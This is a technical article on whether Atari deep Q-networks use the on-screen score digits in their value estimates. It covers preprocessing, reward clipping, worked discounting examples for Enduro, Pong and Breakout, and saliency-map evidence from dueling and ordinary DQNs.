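# On-screen score displays and the value estimates of Atari deep Q-networks

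## How an Atari Q-network receives the screen and the reward

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that learns to play a video game from the picture on the screen. It estimates the future reward for each possible joystick move, and the program around it makes the move with the highest estimate. Researchers at DeepMind developed the method on games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, and those games have been a standard test for learning programs ever since. Most of them show the player's score on the screen, so a DQN receives the digits along with the rest of the picture, and some trained networks respond to them. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) reports that one part of its network was sensitive to the score in the driving game Enduro. This needs explaining because the score records past success, while the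 network's task is to estimate future reward.

### States, rewards and Q-values

In reinforcement learning, an agent (here, the game-playing program) learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. At each time step, the agent takes an action a in state s, and the environment returns a reward r and a new state s′. On Atari, the action is one of up to 18 combinations of joystick position and fire button, and the reward is the change in the game's score.

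An agent that maximised only its next reward would play badly. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a bat to knock bricks out of a wall, the move that saves the ball comes many steps before the brick breaks. So the agent maximises the discounted return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones weighted less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives a hundred steps from now adds about 0.37 to the return. Researchers compare agents by their score, which is the undiscounted sum of the rewards in an episode. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) note in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that agents still tend to play better when they train on the discounted sum.

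The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected discounted return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The state value V(s) is the expected discounted return from state s, averaged over the actions the policy would choose. For an agent that always picks the best action, V(s) equals the highest Q-value in that state. Neither value includes points the agent has already won.

A DQN learns its Q-values from its own later estimates. After each step the learning algorithm forms a target

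y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over all actions a′ available in the new state. The idea is that the return from here must equal the reward just received plus the discounted best return from the next state. If the game has ended, no next state exists and the target is simply r. The algorithm then changes the network's weights so that Q(s, a) moves closer to y.

Suppose a Breakout network outputs a Q-value of 2.0 for "move left". The agent moves left, a brick breaks, the reward is 1, and the highest Q-value in the next state is 1.5. With γ = 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 1.5 = 2.485, which is 0.485 above the old estimate. If the Q-values were stored in a table with one entry for each state and action, an update with a step size of 0.1 would raise that entry to 2.0485. A DQN instead takes a gradient step on the squared error, which pushes the output for this screen towards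 2.485 and also shifts the outputs for similar screens. Two screens that differ only in their score digits share nearly all their pixels, so an update on one will usually carry over to the other unless the network has learned to distinguish the digits.

Two other techniques keep the learning stable. The algorithm computes max Q(s′, a′) with an older copy of the network, which it updates only occasionally. It also stores its experience in a replay memory and trains on random samples from it, because successive frames are too similar. The agent mostly acts greedily, taking the action with the highest Q-value, but during training it also makes random moves at a rate ε to explore. In the first DQN paper, *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) lowered ε from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames.

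### From the console screen to the input layer

Nearly all of this research uses the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), a software layer around an Atari emulator. Bellemare, Naddaf, Veness and Bowling introduced ALE in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012). The emulated console draws a picture 160 pixels wide and 210 high, from a palette of 128 colours, sixty times a second. This is more detail than a learning program needs, and the usual preprocessing discards most of it.

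The first step is frame skipping, in which the agent chooses an action about every fourth frame and repeats it on the frames between. This leaves about fifteen decisions a second, so the hundred steps in the discounting example last under seven seconds of play. Some objects flicker because the console could not always draw every object on every frame, so the preprocessing merges two successive frames to show them all. It then converts the picture to greyscale, shrinks it to 84×84 pixels, and stacks the four most recent pictures into one input of 84×84×4 numbers. The stack shows which way the ball is moving, which a single picture cannot. The *ALE Release Notes* from the Farama Foundation, which now maintains ALE, still describe skipping, stacking and resizing as the standard preprocessing.

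The stack spans about a fifth of a second from its oldest picture to its newest. If the score changes within that time, the input contains both the old and new digits, and the network could in principle detect the change. The network has no other memory, so anything it registers about earlier play has to be visible on the current screen, in the gaps in the wall, the lives left or the score digits.

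The console screen has 33,600 pixels and is shrunk to an 84×84 input of 7,056, so each input pixel covers nearly five screen pixels. The width falls by a factor of 1.9 and the height by 2.5. A digit eight pixels wide and ten high, a plausible size though games differ, would shrink to roughly four by four, leaving about 17 of its 80 pixels. A six-digit score would fill about 100 pixels, or 1.4 per cent of the input, and a 3 may differ from an 8 by only two or three grey pixels. However, the digits never move, unlike most objects in the game. Because the network's later layers have separate weights for separate places on the screen, it can learn to distinguish digits at a fixed spot without having to locate them first.

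All this assumes that the score digits reach the network, and in the first DQN they may not have. Mnih and colleagues shrank the screen to 110 rows by 84 columns, then cropped it to an 84×84 square that "roughly captures the playing area". They cropped it because their software for running convolutions on graphics processors expected square images. The crop removed 26 of the 110 rows, or about 50 of the 210 rows on the console screen, but the paper doesn't say which rows. Breakout and Space Invaders show the score at the top of the screen and Enduro shows its counter at the bottom, so the same crop could remove one display and keep the other.

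The better-known version of DQN, which DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2015, rescaled the whole screen to 84×84 without cropping, so the score display stayed in the input at a smaller size. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) used the same network, with four rescaled grey frames as input. However, *Back to Basics* (2018), a study of evolution strategies on Atari games, resized the image and then cropped it to 84×84. Checking a claim about a network and its score display therefore requires knowing that experiment's preprocessing, because a network cannot respond to digits that the crop has removed.

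### Two routes out of the emulator

An Atari game keeps its score in the console's 128 bytes of working memory. ALE reads the score from there and passes the change to the learning algorithm as the reward. The game's own code separately draws the score on the screen as digits, so the reward does not come from the picture. Defazio and Graepel (2014) note in *A Comparison of Learning Algorithms on the Arcade Learning Environment* that ALE's developers had to provide for each game individually, because every game needs its own routine for extracting the score.

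ALE sends the screen and the reward as separate data. The *Arcade Learning Environment Technical Manual* (Machado, Hausknecht and Bellemare, 2018) prints a sample message that contains the memory, then the 33,600 pixels of the screen, and then "0,1", which means that the game is still running and the last reward was 1. According to the Farama Foundation's documentation, current versions also return the observation and the reward as separate values at each step.

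The network's only input is pixels. The learning algorithm receives the change in game score from the emulator as a number and uses it as the reward in the target y. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) loosely describes the network itself as receiving this number. Each entry in the replay memory also stores the reward separately from the pictures, with one stack of pictures from before the action, the action, the reward and one stack from after. Once training is over, the reward plays no part in choosing actions.

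An experimenter can therefore paint over the score digits, or replace them with other digits, before the picture reaches the network, without changing any reward. In ordinary play, the digits and the reward are tightly correlated because both come from the same bytes of memory. This correlation makes it easy to mistake the timing. When the agent breaks a brick, the reward belongs to the step just taken, and the higher score appears on the screen that follows. The Q-values of that new screen no longer include the reward for that brick. A rise in the score shows that a reward has already been received, and it predicts further reward only if scoring now tends to go with scoring later.

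### Reward clipping

The reward used in training also differs in size from the points shown on screen. Some games award one point at a time and others hundreds, and a learning rate that suits one kind of game would fail on the other. Mnih and colleagues therefore set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 during training, and left zeros unchanged. This reward clipping keeps the errors on a similar scale in every game, but it also prevents the agent from distinguishing a large reward from a small one, as they acknowledged.

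According to the Farama Foundation's documentation, the points for a brick in Breakout depend on its colour. In training, however, every brick counts as 1, whatever its points. An agent that breaks a one-point, a four-point and a seven-point brick adds 12 to the displayed score but receives a training reward of 3. The displayed score is therefore not a fixed multiple of the reward that the network learns to predict, and two games that both show 40 points may have brought quite different amounts of training reward. Machado and colleagues report that some agents used an older scheme that kept rewards in proportion by dividing each one by the size of the first non-zero reward the agent received.

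Clipping is one of several reasons the displayed score can differ from the return a network learns to predict. Machado and colleagues report that the 2015 DQN ended a training episode whenever the agent lost a life, though evaluation ran to the end of the game. The return such a network learns to predict stops at the lost life, while the displayed total carries over to the next one. Some games also display something other than a point total. In Enduro, the driver has to overtake 200 cars on the first day and 300 on each later day, according to Farama Foundation's *Enduro* page. The screen shows how many cars are left to pass, so the number falls as the agent earns reward.

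### Three hypotheses, and two kinds of agent

The score digits could affect the network's value estimates in several ways. The network may treat them as a reward signal, with a high or rising number counting as good in itself. It may use them as a clock to tell how far the episode has run. It may also use them like any other feature of the game state, because they indicate how much reward remains to be won. Finally, the digits may be of no use, and the network may respond to them through some accident of training.

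Some of the evidence on these hypotheses comes from agents that are not Q-networks. A2C and PPO, two widely used algorithms, are actor-critic methods, in which, as Defazio and Graepel describe it, an actor maintains the policy and a critic estimates value. The agent picks its moves from the actor's output. A DQN has no separate policy and uses its Q-values both to estimate value and to choose moves. If the score digits raised all the Q-values in a state by the same amount, the network's estimate of that state would change but its greedy move would not. To alter play, the digits must raise the Q-value of one action relative to another. In an actor-critic agent, the critic serves only to train the actor, so after training one could delete the critic, along with any response to the score in its output, without changing the agent's moves.

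## What a score display can tell a value function

A Q-value counts only future reward, while the score display shows the total reward the agent has already received. If two moments in a game differ only in the displayed number, and the game's program does not use that number, any sequence of moves will bring the same rewards with the same probabilities from both. The best achievable return and the exact Q-value of every action are therefore also the same. This means the digits are needed to compute exact Q-values only where they help predict future reward and the rest of the screen does not already show the same information.

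In some games the number helps. In Pong it determines when the game ends, in Enduro it is the count of cars still to pass, and in Breakout it shows whether the player faces the first or second wall of bricks. How much this can change a value depends on the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, a reward 500 decisions away, or about 33 seconds of play, is weighted at less than 1 per cent. A number that helps predict only what will happen several minutes from now can therefore hardly change the value, however accurate the prediction.

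The calculations below use γ = 0.99 and rewards clipped to 1. The scoring rates are illustrative round numbers, and each case assumes the agent scores steadily and doesn't crash or lose a life.

### Enduro: cars left to pass

Activision's *National Enduro Rules and Regulations* (1983), the manual for Enduro, places the meter of cars left to pass in the lower right corner of the instrument panel. Green flags appear when the driver has passed enough cars, and driving on adds miles to the total. The game ends at daybreak if the driver still has cars left to pass. The Farama Foundation documents a reward of 1 for each vehicle overtaken but doesn't specify whether cars overtaken after the target is met also count, and the calculation assumes that they don't.

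Suppose the agent passes one car every ten decisions and the next car is ten decisions away. That car adds 0.99¹⁰ = 0.904 to the value, the car after it adds 0.904², and so on. With k cars left, and ignoring the next day,

V(k) = 0.904 + 0.904² + … + 0.904ᵏ = 9.46 (1 − 0.904ᵏ).

The value is about 9.46 with 200 cars left, 9.40 with 50, 6.90 with 13 and 0.90 with one. It falls by only 0.06 over the first 150 cars of the day, then by 2.5 over the next 37. A network could therefore misread the meter for most of the day and still estimate the value almost as accurately. The meter matters a great deal for the last 13 cars, which take less than nine seconds of play.

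Near daybreak, the next day's cars add noticeably to the value. If the new day starts 100 decisions after the last required car, they add 3.46 when the flags appear. If it starts 500 decisions after, they add 0.06. Calculating the exact value therefore requires the time of day as well as the meter reading, and Activision's manual advises players to watch the lighting and scenery to judge the time remaining.

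More cars left on the meter normally mean more reward to come, but close to daybreak they can mean less, because the agent is about to lose. Suppose 100 decisions remain in the day, enough to pass ten cars. With five cars left on the meter, the agent passes them and then starts a new day, for a value of about 7.20. With 50 left, it passes ten cars and the game ends, for a value of about 6.00. If cars passed after the target did earn reward, this risk of losing would be the main reason for an exact Q-function to depend on the meter.

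The same instrument panel also shows an odometer and a day number. Activision uses these two to measure the player's result, but the emulator rewards cars passed, so the game's score differs from the training reward. The odometer rises with distance and would be a fair measure of elapsed time. The day number predicts difficulty, because the other cars drive faster and spread out more across the road each day. A network that responds to the panel may be responding to any of the three numbers, but only the number of cars left to pass falls as the network earns reward.

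### Pong: points left in the game

According to the manual for Atari's *Video Olympics* (1977), the cartridge that contains Pong, a player scores a point when the opponent misses the ball, and the first player to reach 21 wins. The score is part of Pong's rules because it determines when play stops.

If a strong agent wins a point every 60 decisions and never loses one, each point is worth 0.99⁶⁰ = 0.547 times as much as the one before it. The value is about 1.21 at the start of the game, 1.15 with five points left, 0.85 with two and 0.55 with one, so the score digits matter little until the last few points.

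Only the score shows how many points remain. If an experimenter hid it, the last rally of the game would look like the first, and the network would have to give both the same value. The best single estimate would be about 1.14, the average over all 21 points. That is close to correct for most of the game but twice the true value on the last point, so hiding the score would make the value estimate worse in a small, predictable part of each game.

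The calculation leaves out lost points. According to the Farama Foundation, the agent loses points when the ball passes its own paddle. For an agent that loses every rally at the same pace, the value is −1.15 when the opponent is five points from winning and −0.55 when the opponent is one point away. The value rises with the opponent's score because the agent has fewer points left to lose. For an agent that wins and loses about equally often, gains and losses nearly cancel, so the score has little effect on the value. A Pong agent usually loses at the start of training and wins by the end, so to stay accurate, its network would have to change how it responds to the digits.

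It is less clear that the agent needs the score to play well. In *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) show a saliency map of a strong actor-critic agent that highlights both the opponent and the score board. When they covered the left and upper parts of the screen, ordinary DQNs failed to learn an effective policy. But the mask hid the opponent along with the score, and the missing opponent is enough to explain the failure, because the best shots in Pong are the ones the opponent cannot reach.

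### Breakout: the same wall twice

Breakout has two walls, and the second appears when the player clears the first. Each wall has 108 bricks worth 432 points in total. A brick's value depends on its row, so the gaps in the wall already show how many points the player has won from it. The score display can add only which wall the player is on. For example, an untouched wall is the first if the score is 0 and the second if it is 432.

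This is information about future reward, since 216 bricks remain in one case and 108 in the other. Suppose the agent breaks one brick every 20 decisions. Each brick is then worth 0.99²⁰ = 0.818 times as much as the one before, and the value with m bricks left is 4.49 (1 − 0.818ᵐ). The true values of the two fresh walls both round to 4.49 and differ by about two billionths, because the extra bricks are more than 2,000 decisions away and are discounted to almost nothing.

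The difference in value grows as the wall empties. When n bricks remain, a player on the first wall can expect another 108 afterwards, while a player on the second can expect none. The difference is 4.49 × 0.818ⁿ, assuming the new wall appears at once. That is 0.08 with 20 bricks left, 0.60 with ten and 3.67 with one. The last bricks usually take longer because the ball is less likely to hit them. If the final brick took 200 decisions instead of 20, the difference would shrink from 3.67 to 0.60. Even so, on some Breakout screens the score is the only sign of whether more reward is coming, though many agents will rarely reach them.

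An exact Q-function doesn't need the score digits to value the rest of the game. But a trained network only approximates that function, and the digits may make the approximation easier. To count the missing bricks, the network has to combine information from across the wall, whereas the score appears in a fixed place and rises with every brick destroyed. A network could learn to use the score as a rough measure of how much of the wall is gone.

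In Breakout, a higher score means fewer bricks left. If the network uses the digits as a state feature, raising the number should lower its value estimate or leave it unchanged. If it treats the score as a reward signal, raising the number should increase the estimate. The hypotheses differ in the direction of the change, so a saliency map that shows only how strongly the score pixels affect the output cannot separate them. For most of the day in Enduro, a higher number on the meter means more reward to come, so both hypotheses predict that raising it will increase the estimate.

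In Breakout, the sign of a change in the value estimate is informative only if the wall of bricks stays the same while the score digits change. In ordinary play, a higher score can coincide with more reward in the near future. A player who opens a tunnel at the side of the wall can send the ball above it, where it breaks many bricks in quick succession. By then the score is already well above zero. If value estimates rise with the score, the open tunnel would explain it, so this pattern alone doesn't show that the network treats the score as a reward.

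### When elapsed time affects value

A clock is useful for estimating value only if future reward depends on the time. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the case where an episode always stops after a fixed number of steps. With n steps left, the return has only n terms:

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁

When an episode has a time limit, the value of a state depends on the time left as well as on what the screen shows. An agent that can't observe the time left has to give the same value to situations with different amounts of it, a problem known as state aliasing. Its training targets conflict because the target is just the last reward when the limit cuts the episode off, but on other visits to the same state it also includes the estimated value of the next state. The agent learns an inaccurate average of the two. If the limit never changes,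 elapsed time gives the agent the same information as remaining time, because one determines the other.

Their smallest example has two states. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It can never leave B, and every further step there gives a reward of -1. The time changes the best action as well as the value, because the best policy is to wait in A and jump on the last step. An agent that knows the time can learn this policy, but if the episode lasts more than one step, an agent that doesn't know the time can do no better than always stay in A.

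Pardo and colleagues also used PPO, the actor-critic algorithm, to train agents to balance a simulated pendulum, with a limit of 1,000 steps. One version received the remaining time as an extra input and quickly learned a value that fell as the limit approached. The standard version learned a nearly constant value, an average over the episode. A network's value estimates should flatten in the same way if it loses its only indication of how much time has passed.

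Discounting limits the effect of remaining time, as it limits the effect of the score. If reward arrives at a steady rate, the value with 500 decisions left is over 99 per cent of what it would be with no time limit. With 100 decisions left it is 63 per cent, and with 20 it is 18 per cent. Atari experiments often stop an episode after 30 minutes of play, or about 27,000 decisions. This limit would noticeably change the value only in the last 2 per cent of a full-length episode, and in many games the agent loses long before then.

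Experimenters can also remove the dependence. When a time limit exists only to make training convenient, Pardo and colleagues recommend that the target at the cut-off still include the estimated value of the next state, as if the game had continued. The agent then learns the value of unlimited play and doesn't need a clock. This recommendation doesn't apply to daybreak in Enduro, because the game itself imposes that limit.

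A score display is a flawed clock because it counts successes, and two episodes can reach the same score after very different lengths of time. Pong could be used to test whether a network treats the score as a clock or as a state feature. At both 20–0 and 20–19 the leader needs one more point, but the players have completed 20 rallies at the first score and 39 at the second. For an agent that hardly ever loses a rally, the true value is about 0.55 at either score. If an experimenter changed the displayed score from 20–0 to 20–19, a network that used the digits to count the points left should barely respond, while one that used them to estimate elapsed time should respond as if the game had run much longer.

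### Information that value needs and play does not

Even when the digits predict future reward, the agent may not need them to choose its next move. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an accurate value estimate generally requires more information than a good policy. They illustrate this with Ninja, a game from Procgen, a set of games with program-generated levels. Two Ninja levels begin with the same arrangement of objects against different backgrounds, and moving right is the best action in both. A trained PPO agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50.

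The agent receives a reward of 10 at the goal and nothing before it. At γ = 0.99, the start of the short level would be worth 7.86 and the start of the long one 6.05. A network cannot infer this difference from the objects in view, so it can estimate both values correctly only if it recognises the level, for instance by its background, which is black in the short level and blue in the long one. The network can learn to associate black with a high value, although the colour has no effect on the game.

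Raileanu and Fergus support the argument by measuring value estimates over an episode. In one Ninja level, the estimate of a PPO agent trained on 200 levels rose almost linearly as the agent approached the goal, so its network must have encoded how many steps remained. The estimate of an agent trained on 10,000 levels did not rise linearly. That agent played better on new levels, but its value estimates were less accurate.

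They then trained separate networks for the policy and the value. The policy network also predicted the advantage, or how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour. These predictions showed no clear dependence on the step. In a further version, they trained the policy network so that another network could not determine from its features which of two frames came first. On new levels this version scored 163.7, against 162.3 without the extra constraint, on a scale where ordinary PPO scores 100. The difference is well within the spread between runs, so making it harder for the policy to track time did no visible harm to play in these games.

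The same reasoning applies to much of Enduro. Suppose a bad steering move delays every later car by one decision. That lowers the return by 1 per cent, which is 0.095 with 200 cars left and 0.069 with 13. Going from 200 cars to 13 therefore lowers the state value by 2.56, from 9.46 to 6.90, but narrows the gap between the good and bad moves by only 0.026. In a dueling network, which estimates state values and action advantages in separate streams, the value stream should respond to the meter more than the advantage stream does.

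But a good Enduro player does sometimes need the meter. In the manual, the game's designer, Larry Miller, advises players to go only as fast as it takes to pass the required number of cars, because at full speed they will keep hitting other cars. To follow that advice, players have to compare the number of cars left to pass with the time left. They can slow down once they have met the target, but have good reason to take risks if they are still short near daybreak.

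Raileanu and Fergus studied PPO on generated levels, so their results only partly apply to Atari Q-networks. A background that identifies a training level is useless on a new level, whereas the score digits in Breakout mean the same thing in every game of Breakout. A DQN also chooses actions directly from its value estimates, so it has no separate policy to protect. Raileanu and Fergus acknowledge that they lack a firm theoretical argument for why predicting the advantage helps an agent play new levels.

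### Predictions for a changed display

An experimenter can raise, freeze, scramble or hide the displayed score, and researchers have made several such changes in the maze game Amidar. The table shows what each hypothesis predicts for the network's value estimates when the rest of the screen stays the same.

| Hypothesis | Number raised | Number frozen | Number scrambled | Number hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
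| Score as reward signal | Estimates rise | Estimates no longer rise as the agent scores | Estimates go up and down with the number | Estimates fall, most where the number would have been high |
| Score as clock | Estimates shift towards those of a later moment in the episode | Estimates stay near those of the frozen moment | Estimates jump as if between early and late moments | Estimates flatten towards an average over the episode |
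| Score as state feature | Estimates fall in Breakout and, for a winning agent's own score, in Pong; they rise in Enduro except near daybreak | Estimates miss the change in reward left to win | Errors are largest where little reward remains | States that differ only in the number get the same estimate |
| Digits of no use | Estimates change in no consistent direction, or not at all | Little change | Changes bear no steady relation to the number | Estimates may shift, but a network trained without the digits does as well |

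The size of the expected change in the value estimate matters as much as its direction. If an experimenter raises Enduro's meter from 50 to 200, even a network that uses the meter perfectly should change its estimate by only 0.06, so it would look as if it ignored the meter. Raising the meter from 13 to 50 should increase the estimate by 2.5. The best time to test is during the last two or three points in Pong and when the wall is nearly empty in Breakout. Most frames come from earlier in the game, so an average over all frames could hide a real effect.

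Some changes to the displayed score also produce screens that never occur in play. In Breakout, an untouched wall can appear with a score of 0 or 432 but never with 200. The network was never trained on such screens, so its output for them may tell us little about how it normally uses the digits. Hiding the score from a trained network has the same drawback. Training a new network with the score hidden from the start avoids this problem, but it only tests whether a network can do without the digits, and a network trained with them might still use them.

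### Sensitivity without use

A network may also respond to digits that don't improve its predictions, possibly because of coincidences in the training data. In *Learn to Interpret Atari Agents*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2019) built an attention module into a Q-network and tested it on several games, including Enduro. They note that a background object can become important when a game is deterministic and the object happens to accompany reward. An agent that plays almost the same way every time will reach a given score in almost the same situation, so the digits identify that situation. The network may then come to rely on them even if the rest of the screen would have been enough.

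DQN training can also preserve an accidental response to the score display. Suppose that early in training a network happens to add a small bonus to its Q-values for every point on the display. On a step without reward, the next screen shows the same score and receives the same bonus. The training target includes the discounted value of that screen, so it contains 99 per cent of the same error. If the network matched its targets perfectly before each refresh of its older copy, the bonus would shrink by 1 per cent per refresh and take 69 refreshes to halve. Training corrects the bonus faster at the end of a game, because the target there is the final reward alone, and that correction then spreads to earlier states.

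While it lasted, such a bonus would look the same as a score acting as a reward signal, since raising the displayed score would raise the value estimate. Training several networks from different random starting weights would help tell the two apart. An accidental bonus should be positive in some networks and negative in others, whereas a response learned from the game should have the same sign in most of them.

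## Saliency maps of DQN and the dueling network

Much of the evidence that Q-networks respond to the score display comes from saliency maps, which mark the parts of the screen that most affect one of the network's outputs. Researchers make these maps in several ways, and a bright patch over the digits can mean different things depending on the method.

### Gradients, blurring and masking

The simplest method takes the gradient of an output with respect to the pixels, also called the Jacobian. For an output f and a pixel xᵢ, the saliency is

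|∂f/∂xᵢ|

This is the rate at which f changes when that pixel becomes slightly brighter or darker, while every other pixel and all the network's weights stay the same. A single backward pass through the network gives the number for all 28,224 pixels in the input stack. Iyer, Li and colleagues, in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), describe the gradient as a linear approximation. Near a given screen s₀,

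Q(s, a) ≈ wᵀs + b,

where w is the derivative of Q at s₀ and holds one weight for each pixel. The approximation is reliable only close to s₀. Replacing a 3 with an 8 turns several pixels from dark to bright, which is a large change, and the gradient may predict its effect badly.

A further objection comes from Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*. The pixel changes that affect the output most often have no physical meaning and lead to pictures the game would never show, which makes gradient maps hard to read. They blur part of the picture instead. From a frame I they make a blurred copy A(I) and mix it into the original around a point (i, j):

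I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A(I) ⊙ M

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel, and M is a mask that is strongest at (i, j) and fades as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. The saliency of the point for the value estimate is

½ |V(I) − V(I′)|²

The policy's saliency score adds up the squared changes in the outputs for all the actions. Only the current frame is blurred, not the earlier frames in the agent's memory. Squaring removes the direction of the effect, so a blur that lowers V from 5.0 to 4.8 and one that raises it to 5.2 both score 0.02, half the square of the change.

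Blurring should obscure score digits well, because a small 3 and a small 8 would look much the same once blurred. However, the actor-critic agents that Greydanus and colleagues studied may never have received the digits. The preprocessing halved the screen to 105 rows by 80 columns and then cropped the "game space" to an 80×80 square. The paper doesn't specify which 25 rows this removed. If their maps don't highlight a score, the crop may be the reason.

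Iyer and colleagues remove whole objects. Their program finds each object by comparing the screen with stored pictures of it, paints over it in the background colour, and runs the network again. The effect of the object is

w = Q(s, a) − Q(sₒ, a),

where sₒ is the screen without the object and a is the action the agent chose on the original screen. This formula keeps the sign. Iyer and colleagues call an object "good" if w is positive, since the Q-value is higher when the object is there, and "bad" if w is negative. In Ms. Pac-Man, where the agent eats pellets and avoids ghosts, those labels make sense.

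The labels "good object" and "bad object" are less suited to a score display. Suppose a Breakout network has learned that a high score means few bricks are left, and its output for an empty display is close to its output for a low score. Covering a high score would then raise the Q-value, so the score would count as a bad object even though it does the player no harm. Whether the Q-value rises or falls depends on how the network responds to an empty display, which never appeared in training.

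The methods can also give different results for the same pixels. Where part of the score display is already black, covering it with black changes nothing, but the gradient there may still be large because a bright pixel would make a different digit.

### The dueling architecture

In an ordinary DQN, each Q-value combines how good the situation is with how much the choice of action matters. A gradient map of one Q-value can't show which of the two the score digits affect. Wang and colleagues designed the dueling network to estimate them separately. The screen first passes through three convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, as in the 2015 DQN. The network then splits into two streams, each with a hidden layer of 512 units. The value stream outputs a single number V(s), and the advantage stream outputs a number A(s, a) for every action. The last step combines them:

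Q(s, a) = V(s) + (A(s, a) − mean A(s, ·)),

where the mean runs over all available actions.

If the network only added V and A, the split between them would be arbitrary. Q-values of 5.3, 5.0 and 4.7 could come from V = 5 with advantages of 0.3, 0 and −0.3, or from V = 4 with advantages of 1.3, 1.0 and 0.7. V could rise with the score digits while all the advantages fell by the same amount, leaving the Q-values unchanged. A saliency map of the value stream would therefore be weak evidence of what the Q-values depend on.

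Subtracting the mean advantage makes the average Q-value equal V(s), so if the score digits raise V(s) by 0.2, they also raise the average Q-value by 0.2. Neither stream has its own training target. Instead, the learning algorithm compares the combined Q-values with their targets, and the error trains both streams through the formula that combines them.

### The score in Enduro

Wang and colleagues mapped the value stream using the absolute gradient of V, and the advantage stream using the absolute gradient of the highest advantage. They overlaid both maps in red on the grey game frames. Their example is Enduro, in which their dueling agent averaged 2,258 points, compared with 729 for the 2015 DQN and 861 for a human player.

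The paper describes two moments of play. In the first, no car is in front of the player. The value map highlights the score and the road, particularly the horizon, where new cars appear, while the advantage map shows little. In the second, a car is immediately in front, and the advantage map highlights it. Wang and colleagues explain that steering hardly matters until a car is close enough to hit, while a car on the horizon could affect later reward.

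The saliency maps provide little evidence about the score because they cover only a few example frames from one game. The text mentions the score twice, but the figure's caption says only that the value stream responds to the road and the advantage stream to cars immediately in front. The paper links to videos but doesn't measure how often or how strongly the maps highlight the score.

It also doesn't specify which of the three numbers on Enduro's instrument panel counts as "the score". For an agent that passes one car every ten decisions, a one-car difference on the meter of cars left to pass changes the value by 0.27 when 13 are left, 0.007 when 50 are left, and practically nothing when 200 are left. If the network used the meter accurately, the meter would be dark on the value map at the start of the day and bright towards the end.

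The day number predicts how hard the traffic is to pass, so it could matter throughout the day. If harder traffic slowed the agent from one car every ten decisions to one every twelve, the value early in the day would fall from 9.46 to 7.80. A bright panel with 200 cars still to pass would therefore suggest that the network is responding to the day number rather than the meter, or that its response doesn't help the estimate. The text doesn't give the meter reading for either frame.

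### How a response in the value stream can affect play

The two maps suggest that the score affects the dueling network's estimate of the state's value more than its choice of action. V(s) and the mean advantage that the network subtracts are the same for every action, so the action with the highest advantage always has the highest Q-value. Wang and colleagues point out that the agent therefore needs only the advantage stream to choose an action.

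In a trained dueling network, score digits that affect only the value stream cannot change greedy play. It is harder to establish that they affect only that stream, because both streams take input from the same convolutional layers, and gradients from both update those layers during training. If the value stream's gradients train the layers to detect digits, the advantage stream receives that information too. Its weights may cancel out the digits' effect, but the architecture doesn't guarantee this.

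A dark advantage map doesn't rule out an effect, because small differences in advantage can decide a move. In Seaquest, a submarine game, Wang and colleagues trained an ordinary network with double DQN, a variant in which the current network picks the next action and the older copy evaluates it. The average state value was about 15, while the average gap between the values of the best and second-best actions was about 0.04. A shift of 0.04 would be invisible in a map of the state value, but it could change the agent's move. Wang and colleagues don't say how they scaled the brightness of the two Enduro maps, so the maps may not be comparable.

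The advantage map also covers only the action with the highest advantage. The digits could change which action the network chooses by changing the output for another action. They could also raise all the advantages by the same amount, which would brighten the map if it uses the stream's raw output but would not change the choice.

Training provides a less direct route, because each target includes the value of the next screen. Suppose the value stream adds 0.1 for every point on the display, an accidental bonus of the kind described earlier. In Breakout, if one move breaks a one-point brick and another doesn't, the screen after the first move shows one point more. With γ = 0.99, the target for the scoring move is then 0.099 too high relative to the other. To match its targets, the network has to put that difference into the advantages of the earlier screen. This error in the value stream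 can thus become a slight preference for scoring sooner. The preference would remain if an experimenter later hid the digits, since the advantage stream could produce it from the positions of the ball and the bat.

V(s) also only approximates the state value, because it equals the average Q-value rather than the highest. With Q-values of 5.3, 5.0 and 4.7, the state value is 5.3 and V is 5.0. Wang and colleagues considered subtracting the highest advantage instead of the mean, which would make V equal to the highest Q-value, but they found training more stable with the mean. They describe V as "off-target by a constant", which is the same for every action on a given screen but can vary between screens. When a car is close ahead in Enduro, several moves end in a crash and pull the average down, even if one safe move remains. The value map therefore partly reflects how bad the agent's worse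 options are.

### Score pixels in ordinary DQNs

Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, looked for effects of the score in ordinary DQNs. They were concerned about games that repeat the same screen. Breakout's second wall differs from the first only in the score, so a network that has overfitted to the score pixels might not apply what it learned on the first wall to the second. They note that the best agents of the time scored around 450 points out of a possible 896, or about one wall. (They count 448 points to a wall rather than 432.)

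To test the idea, they made gradient maps of the value prediction for several games and found large gradients at the score pixels. The figure doesn't name the games, but the paper studies three: Breakout, Seaquest and Pac-Man. They concluded that DQN bases its estimates on these pixels and proposed training an agent without them, but the paper doesn't report such an experiment.

The maps support the claim that the networks were sensitive to the score, but they don't show that the score stopped the agents at the second wall. Zahavy and colleagues describe another obstacle. When only a few bricks were left, the ball often fell into a fixed pattern of bounces that missed the remaining bricks, and the agent stayed stuck. Wang and colleagues report average Breakout scores of 386 for DQN, 419 for double DQN and 345 for the dueling network. All three are below the score for clearing one wall, so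 many of those games probably ended before a second wall appeared.

A better test would compare how well an agent plays each wall from the same ball position and number of lives. The two fresh walls have nearly the same true value, so an accurate network should treat them alike. If the agent played the second one worse, the score digits would be the most likely cause.

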